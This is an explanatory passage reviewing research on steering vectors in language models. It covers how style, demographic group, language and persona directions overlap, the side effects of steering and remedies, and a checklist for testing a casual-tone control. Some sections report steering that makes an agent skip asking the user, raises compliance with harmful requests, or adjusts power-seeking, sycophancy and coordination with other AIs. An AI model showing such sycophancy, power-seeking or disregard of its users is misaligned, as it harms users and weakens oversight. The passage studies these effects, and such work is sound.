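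Following one model through training removes some of these differences. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) reports that concepts shared across languages emerge early in multilingual pretraining and then remain fairly stable. How well a language aligned with these concepts depended on its similarity to other languages and on the mix of training data. In the multilingual model EuroLLM, a relatively small amount of high-quality text translated into many languages seemed to help alignment more than text paired only with English. But the mix changed between phases of a single training run, so other changes over time could have contributed.

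### Is there enough room?

Language identity needs little space. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* that the number of dimensions needed to represent L languages well grows only in proportion to log L. They count languages as well represented if every language preserves the same similarities between concepts and each word is closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning.

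The paper's construction places a concept vector z and a language vector u in separate dimensions, so the two are always perpendicular. The language vectors must differ enough to be distinguishable but not so much that they push translations apart. In one example, any two of them must have a cosine similarity between 0.9 and 0.99. If 7,000 language vectors are placed at random using 30 dimensions, the chance that some pair breaks this rule is at most 82%. Because that is below 100%, at least one valid arrangement exists, so 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

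Trained models didn't learn this solution. Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages and measured the overlap between the subspace for concepts and the subspace for languages. The overlap was generally high, even after they subtracted the overlap expected between random subspaces. In the one set-up where they measured the size of the language subspace, it took up to half of the available dimensions.

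Bafna and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their definition of the language subspace may exaggerate the overlap because it includes every difference between a text and its translation. If a small model represents a Swahili sentence badly, the difference from the English version includes an error in meaning as well as a change of language, and this error counts towards the overlap.

The proof shows that languages alone don't fill up a model, but it doesn't cover the many other features that also take up space, or establish whether training will find a good arrangement. Still, crowding should mainly produce small overlaps between many features, because directions in thousands of dimensions are easy to keep nearly perpendicular. It doesn't explain a large overlap between two particular attributes well. Training models of different widths on the same text would test the effect of crowding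 more directly.

### Before and after chat training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas from 17 published versions of OLMo-3-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the humour vector barely worked even at the end. The vectors may have existed undetected before then, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. In Apertus-8B, vectors were present in the earliest published version, at 1.4% of pretraining.

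The vectors kept changing after they appeared. The earliest versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the finished chatbot, so chat training didn't create these personas from scratch.

Post-training changed how strongly steering brought out the personas. Training on demonstrations weakened only the impolite persona, probably because the demonstrations were polite. The evil and sycophantic personas weakened in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The impolite and evil vectors had changed in parallel during pretraining, which the researchers suggest may mean that rudeness and malice are intertwined. But the evil persona didn't weaken when the impolite one did, so training could reduce a rude style without reducing the malicious character that often goes with it.

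Chat training can also strengthen associations with demographic groups. Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, had three models choose between 15 groups defined by race, gender or both. All three ranked marginalised groups highest and dominant groups lowest. The base models already had this ordering, and instruction tuning made it several times stronger. A direction in the activations that predicted the ranking overlapped substantially with the direction for gender but not with that for race. Part of the increase may come from tuned models answering these questions more consistently, since a base model that often answers at random will seem to have weaker preferences.

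In another comparison, tuning caused demographic profiles to reduce models' accuracy for some groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave 11 models these profiles and measured whether their judgements moved closer to those of real people in each group. The profiles helped the base models for every group. With the tuned models, they still helped for White people and men but made the judgements less accurate for Black people, Asian people and women.

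These comparisons are closer to causal evidence than comparisons between Qwen and Llama, because each tuned model started as its base version. But tuning changes many things at once, so the comparisons don't show which demonstrations or preferences were responsible. They also measure preferences, judgements and the effects of steering, which could change because a tuned model uses an association more strongly, even if the angle between its style and group directions stays the same.

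### Varying the link between style and group

The approach of Blum and colleagues could also test style and group directly:

1. Invent two groups of writers with different hometowns and hobbies, and generate formal and informal texts by them. Each group writes half of the texts, and half of the texts are informal.
2. Make several training sets that differ only in ρ, the first group's share of the informal texts, from 50% to 100%.
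3. Train models of several widths on each set, with several random starting points.
4. Compute the style vector from new texts that state the writer's group and from texts that give no clue to it except style. Then test erasure and steering.
5. Train some of the models further on demonstrations in which one group always writes formally, and repeat the measurements.

Suppose a model stores style and group separately but infers the group from the style. When the text doesn't state the group, the style vector should be

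s + (2ρ − 1)g

When ρ is 80%, this vector is s + 0.6g, which has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with g. When the text does state the group, the vector should be s alone.

Any overlap that remains in texts that state the group would need another explanation. If it grew with ρ in models of every width, the correlation in the training text would be the likely cause. If it was present even at 50% and shrank in wider models, that would suggest the narrower models lack room to represent style and group separately. If it appeared only after the demonstrations, that would suggest the later training caused it. At 100%, the first group writes every informal text and the second every formal one, so the model can't learn to tell style and group apart from the training data. Any separation there would have to come from the model's own bias towards separate representations.

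## Can one attribute be steered without moving the others?

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to sound more casual without seeming younger or from a different country. An experiment on a model with 35 billion parameters shows why it isn't enough to check that the casual vector is at right angles to the vectors for age and nationality.

### Five vectors with one main effect

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen 3.5 model working as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap trained probes on SAE features to recognise five traits, turned the probes' weights into steering vectors, and ran the model on 50 tasks in each of 36 conditions. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086.

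The table shows how far each vector moved four measures of behaviour, in standard deviations.

| Vector | Didn't ask the user | Tool calls other than asking | Turns taken | Share of calls that ran code or wrote files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
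| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user, including the deference vector, which should have made it ask more. The persistence vector made it give up sooner. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly act on one axis, from asking to acting.

That conclusion is too strong for the persistence and risk-taking vectors. Yap found that they mainly suppressed the model's questions without replacing them with other actions. A run in which the model calls no tools also counts as not asking the user, so these vectors' high scores in the first column probably reflect inaction more than independence.

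The autonomy and tool-use vectors are better evidence. At this strength, the autonomy vector increased tool calls more than the tool-use vector did. But the two vectors also had some distinct effects. With autonomy steering, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with stronger tool-use steering, 88% were web searches.

The small cosines are also less informative than they look, because most of the vectors came from different layers. Only tool use and risk-taking shared a layer, and their cosine similarity was −0.065. Yap didn't try difference-of-means vectors, which worked much better than probe weights for switching a model's output language.

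Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if a later layer adds up their contributions. Suppose v₁ to v₅ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a later layer decides whether to ask the user by measuring how far the activation extends along

u = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅) / √5

This vector also has length 1, and its cosine similarity with each of the five is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so a step of 1 along any of them moves the activation about 0.45 along u. If the model acts whenever the total passes a threshold, a long enough step along any one vector will make it act. This effect depends on the angle each vector makes with u, which the angles between the five vectors don't show.

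It also matters which tokens are steered. The autonomy vector had no significant effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing; it had to be present while the model read the prompt. A side-effect test that steers only the reply may therefore be weak evidence about the side effects in a product that also steers the prompt.

### A large overlap with a small side effect

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with personality traits. They computed difference-of-means vectors for ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B, such as outgoing and solitary, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the steered replies from 0 to 100. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine similarity of 0.601. Steering with the nervous vector at strength 2 raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. The unintended rise in carelessness was 15.4 points, or 18% of the 83.8-point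 rise in nervousness.

Given the cosine similarity, we would expect much more carelessness. If the two vectors are equally long, a step of 2 along "nervous" includes a step of 1.2 along "careless", and steering along "careless" at a strength of 1 raised carelessness to 83.8. So the part the vectors share can't be what makes replies careless. It may be a general departure from the model's composed default manner, since the vectors for "calm" and "dependable" also overlap (0.751) and the unsteered model scores above 90 on both traits.

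Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal, which is hard to reconcile with several cosines above 0.6. Their claim that side effects are predictable has better support. When they added the inventive and nervous vectors, carelessness rose to 11.2, exactly the sum of the baseline and the side effects of each vector alone.

Another test kept the outgoing vector fixed and varied the compassionate one. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, and extraversion rose from 84.2 to 86.1. The side effect was about 15% of the intended change, close to the figure for nervousness and carelessness. Extraversion moved little, but the intended change was also small because the model was already so agreeable.

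Steering a personality trait can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it, such as compliance with harmful requests. Without steering, the model complied with 25.3% of a set of harmful requests. Steering it to be more inventive raised this to 29.8%, and steering it to be more nervous lowered it to 21.1%. These changes are modest, but a developer who checked only the other personality traits would miss them.

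### Personas as subspaces

Malik and ElSherief come closest to testing style, identity and language in one experiment. Their six personas used emoji, wrote in capitals, responded as an Indian assistant, responded only in Chinese, sounded frustrated, or refused to answer. They gave 350 mathematics problems to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with and without each persona instruction, and averaged the activations over each prompt. They then used iterative nullspace projection to remove directions until a linear probe could no longer detect the instruction. The removed directions form the persona's subspace, which had 18–23 dimensions in Llama and 26–36 in Qwen.

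To steer, they split each activation into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it, and changed only the first:

h ← h_content + β h_persona

Setting β to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the persona's part of the activation, and 2 doubles it. This method has more effect where the persona is already strong, whereas a difference-of-means vector adds the same amount to every activation.

The table shows how much the persona's score changed in Llama when Malik and ElSherief turned the persona down and up.

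| Persona | Subspace: down / up | Difference of means: down / up |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | −54.0% / +71.4% | −16.7% / +30.0% |
| Capitals | −15.4% / +15.3% | −21.5% / +15.1% |
| Indian culture | −79.1% / +93.0% | +0.1% / −3.0% |
| Chinese | −44.4% / +6.6% | −51.3% / +0.6% |
| Frustrated | −12.3% / +6.3% | −6.0% / +5.8% |
| Refusal | −4.3% / +1.1% | −21.6% / +0.5% |

The subspace method was far better for emoji and Indian culture, but the difference-of-means vector was better at reducing capitals, Chinese and refusal. In Qwen, the subspace method had large effects on emoji and capitals but very little effect on Chinese. The comparison includes no Qwen results for Indian culture.

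The scores can't separate language from culture. For the Chinese persona, the judge model is instructed to give credit for Chinese characters and cultural references. For Indian culture, it is instructed to count the use of Hindi or Tamil, references to customs, and stereotypes. A reply could therefore score highly on "Indian culture" just by switching to Hindi.

The appendices test whether each persona is separate from the content of the task, but not whether the personas are separate from one another. After Malik and ElSherief projected out the persona's subspace, linear probes detected the persona 49–55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, but nonlinear probes still detected it 63–79% of the time. They also plotted the average activation for each persona. The averages lie in different places, but two subspaces can overlap heavily even if their averages differ. They did not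 check whether turning down Chinese also turns down Indian culture, or whether turning up emoji makes the persona seem younger. They leave steering several personas at once to future work.

One test measured side effects on other instructions, using 66 tasks that combined a ban on commas with other requirements, such as including certain keywords. Weakening the ban lowered compliance with it by 44%, and strengthening it raised compliance by 10%, while average compliance with the other instructions changed by no more than 8%. Answer quality varied more, by up to 20%. This is encouraging for narrow style rules, but commas aren't associated with a social group the way slang or a dialect is.

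Control also depended on the task. Malik and ElSherief measured range as the gap between the persona's scores when turned fully down and fully up. When they transferred the emoji subspace from mathematics problems to general instructions, its range fell by 77%, while the range of the difference-of-means vector grew by 38%. The Chinese subspace lost only 15% of its range, but it was transferred between two sets of mathematics problems. A side-effect test on one task is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

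### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy for an overlap is to subtract it. In the earlier drawing, the casual arrow is (1, 0) and the young arrow is (0.8, 0.6). Removing the part of "casual" that lies along "young" gives

(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

Whether subtracting the overlap helps depends on how later layers read the two attributes. If they measure how far an activation extends along each arrow, the new vector no longer affects youth, but it has only 36% of the original casual arrow's effect on tone. If they instead use the two perfect probes from the drawing, the original arrow already had no effect on youth. The new vector, casual − 0.8 × young, then makes the text just as casual but also makes the writer seem older.

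Making every pair of directions perpendicular is even riskier. In the four models that *Activation-Space Personality Steering* analysed this way, three dimensions accounted for 93–96% of the variation among the five personality directions. For five perpendicular vectors of equal length, the figure would be only 75%, so the real directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions. At most three vectors can be perpendicular to each other in three dimensions, so the other two would have to use dimensions that contain little of the original difference between high and low levels of a trait. Steering along those two would probably be weaker.

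A more selective approach corrects only the overlaps that cause measured harm. StyliTruth did this for style and truthfulness by editing the truth vector and leaving the style vector unchanged.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) leave the steering vectors as they are and change the coordinates, describing an activation by how much of each vector it contains, plus a remainder that the method doesn't touch. The casual, young text at (1.8, 0.6) in the drawing becomes "1 casual, 1 young". To make its tone neutral, the method sets the first number to 0, which subtracts exactly one casual arrow. If we instead measured only how far the text extends along the casual arrow, we would get 1.8. Subtracting all of that would leave the text 0.8 on the formal side, because 0.8 of the 1.8 comes from the young arrow.

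In these coordinates, changing one number still moves the activation along the original steering vector. If the casual vector contains part of a group direction because young people wrote most of the casual examples, the new coordinates won't remove that part. They correct only the size of each step when someone sets several attributes at once.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.87. They measured how much one trait's score varied as they steered another. For strongly related traits, the new coordinates reduced this variation by nearly half, from an average of 1.51 with simple vector addition to 0.83. Setting the traits one after the other in the original coordinates gave 0.36 for the trait set second but 0.98 for the trait set first, because the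 second step partly undid the first.

They also tried to make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user says, while making it warmer.

| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth: vectors added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth: new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

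The new coordinates recovered some of the warmth, but the model was still colder than before steering. This may be partly because hardly any training examples lay in the region of activations that is warm without being sycophantic. Setting the traits with the new coordinates, rather than without them, also worsened scores on tests of bias (from 72 to 69.5), toxicity (96 to 95) and truthfulness (84 to 78.5).

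Other methods rotate the activation instead of adding to it. *ORBIT* (2026) combines several rotations after finding that tone vectors interfere when added. At one layer, "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine similarity of 0.46, and "concise" and "expert" had −0.45. If all the vectors have length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation 1.46 along each of them, while adding the second pair moves it only 0.55. Rotation keeps the activation's length constant, however many attributes are combined. But if a direction also encodes other attributes, rotating towards it still changes them.

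### Why some interference always remains

No choice of vectors can remove all interference if, as Gao and colleagues argue, models represent more independent attributes than they have dimensions.

The overlap this forces can be very small, however. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the average squared cosine similarity between different directions is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

With 100,000 attributes in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.00023, which corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of 0.015, far below the 0.601 between "nervous" and "careless".

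Gao and colleagues also ask why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. For each prompt, they imagine the ideal step from the model's current activation to one that would produce a fluent reply with the desired attribute. They treat this step as the axis of a cylinder. A real steering vector, averaged over many examples, points partly along the axis and partly perpendicular to it. If its cosine similarity with the ideal step is 0.9, the perpendicular part is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times the vector's length. This part may strengthen the desired attribute on one prompt and a competing attribute on another.

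According to the proofs, we can predict the size of the sideways part but not its effect, because different mixtures of attributes can produce the same direction. The proofs assume an idealised space in which each point corresponds to one output, so they don't establish that real models are equally unpredictable. They are still a good reason to look at individual replies, since a small average side effect could come from large effects on a few prompts.

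Braun compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found two signs that a steering vector would work reliably. The differences between the paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Gao and colleagues cite later work in which separation didn't consistently predict success. Both signs concern only the intended behaviour, so a vector could show both and still change the perceived group, especially if all its training examples were contaminated in the same way.

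The side effects of steering also depend on its strength. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), stronger steering made replies steadily less coherent and relevant, while the intended attribute peaked at moderate strengths and then declined. Styles and formats reached some of the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and began to decline at lower strengths.

### When the same words carry both styles

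Developers usually set a tone with an instruction, and instructions have side effects too. Cho and colleagues tested 13 style words in eight models and two kinds of conversation, and found that instructing models to be "friendly" made many of them less professional. A judge model compared each styled reply with a neutral one of similar length and picked the one that showed more of each style. If an instruction had no effect on a style it didn't mention, the judge would pick the styled reply 50% of the time. The actual rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Similarity in meaning between the style words explained only about 13% of the variation in these rates.

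Attempts to correct the largest side effects used extra instructions, steering and two kinds of training. These methods often moved the affected style in the right direction but commonly weakened the style the user had asked for.

Their explanation is that the same words and content often express both styles. "Hey, great question!" is friendlier than "Thank you for your enquiry" but also less professional. Even if a model stored friendliness and professionalism along perfectly separate directions, it would still have to produce a greeting, and readers would judge it on both. Changing the activations can help only if the model can produce wording that is friendly without sounding unprofessional.

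If readers associate a slang word with teenagers, a reply that uses it will sound young regardless of what the model represents. Choosing a different casual word may then work better than correcting the steering vector.

### Three controls that could go wrong

If a bank adds a "casual" setting to its assistant using a steering vector built from social media posts by mostly young writers, customers may find that the assistant now sounds like a teenager or imitates a dialect they don't speak. Measuring only formality wouldn't reveal this, so the bank would also have to ask readers who they think wrote the replies.

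Suppose a recruitment company finds that its model rates applicants lower when they write in African American English, then closes the gap by erasing the dialect direction from the model's representations. The model may now interpret "He be working late" as describing one evening rather than a habit, or may no longer write in the dialect when an applicant asks it to. The company needs to test whether the model can still understand and write the dialect, as well as whether its ratings are fair.

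Malik and ElSherief's experiment with an "unbiased assistant" persona raises a similar problem. Strengthening this persona made the model answer "unknown" more often to questions that invite stereotypes. That answer is correct when the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer and wrong when it does, so a fair evaluation has to score the two cases separately, as theirs did.

A third developer monitors and corrects a chatbot's persona using a threshold set on English replies. As with the Assistant Axis, this can change the chatbot's normal manner in other languages, which users who write only in English won't see.

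### Checking a style control before use

A developer can catch many of these failures by measuring the output directly:

1. Decide beforehand which attributes must stay the same and how much change in each is acceptable.
2. Collect prompts that cross the users' styles, groups and languages with the tasks the model will perform. Include prompts that reveal nothing about the user.
3. Generate replies without steering, with each version of the control, and with a random vector of the same length.
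4. Adjust the strengths until the versions change the intended style equally, and reject any that make the text incoherent. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), for example, treats a rise in perplexity of more than 50% as a failure.
5. Ask speakers of each language and dialect to score a sample without knowing which replies the control has changed, and check any automatic scorer against them.
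6. Compare the changes within each group, language and task, and read the worst replies.

The table gives invented results for a casual setting. Vector A comes from ordinary casual and formal texts, and vector B from texts balanced by the writer's age.

| Measure | No steering | Random vector | Vector A | Vector B | Acceptable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual tone, 0–100 (target) | 20 | 22 | 60 | 60 | +40 wanted |
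| Readers think the writer is under 25 | 10% | 11% | 26% | 13% | up to +5 points |
| Reply is in the user's language | 99% | 98% | 97% | 98% | down to −2 points |
| Reply keeps all the facts | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% | down to −2 points |

Vector A fails because it raises the share of replies that sound young by 16 percentage points. Vector B mostly fixes this but loses too many facts. The random vector loses only one point, so general disturbance doesn't explain B's loss. The next step would be to try B at a lower strength and accept a less casual tone.

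The averages may hide larger problems for some users. If a third of the test users write in a dialect, A's 16-point rise could be the average of a 40-point rise for them and a 4-point rise for everyone else, since (40 + 2 × 4)/3 = 16. A developer who saw only the average would underestimate the effect on dialect speakers by more than half.

With 400 replies per column, the 95% confidence interval for B's 3-point rise in perceived youth runs from about −1 to 7 points, so B might exceed the limit of 5. With 2,500 per column, the interval narrows to about 1 to 5 points. To check the limit separately for dialect speakers, the developer would need about that many replies to them alone.
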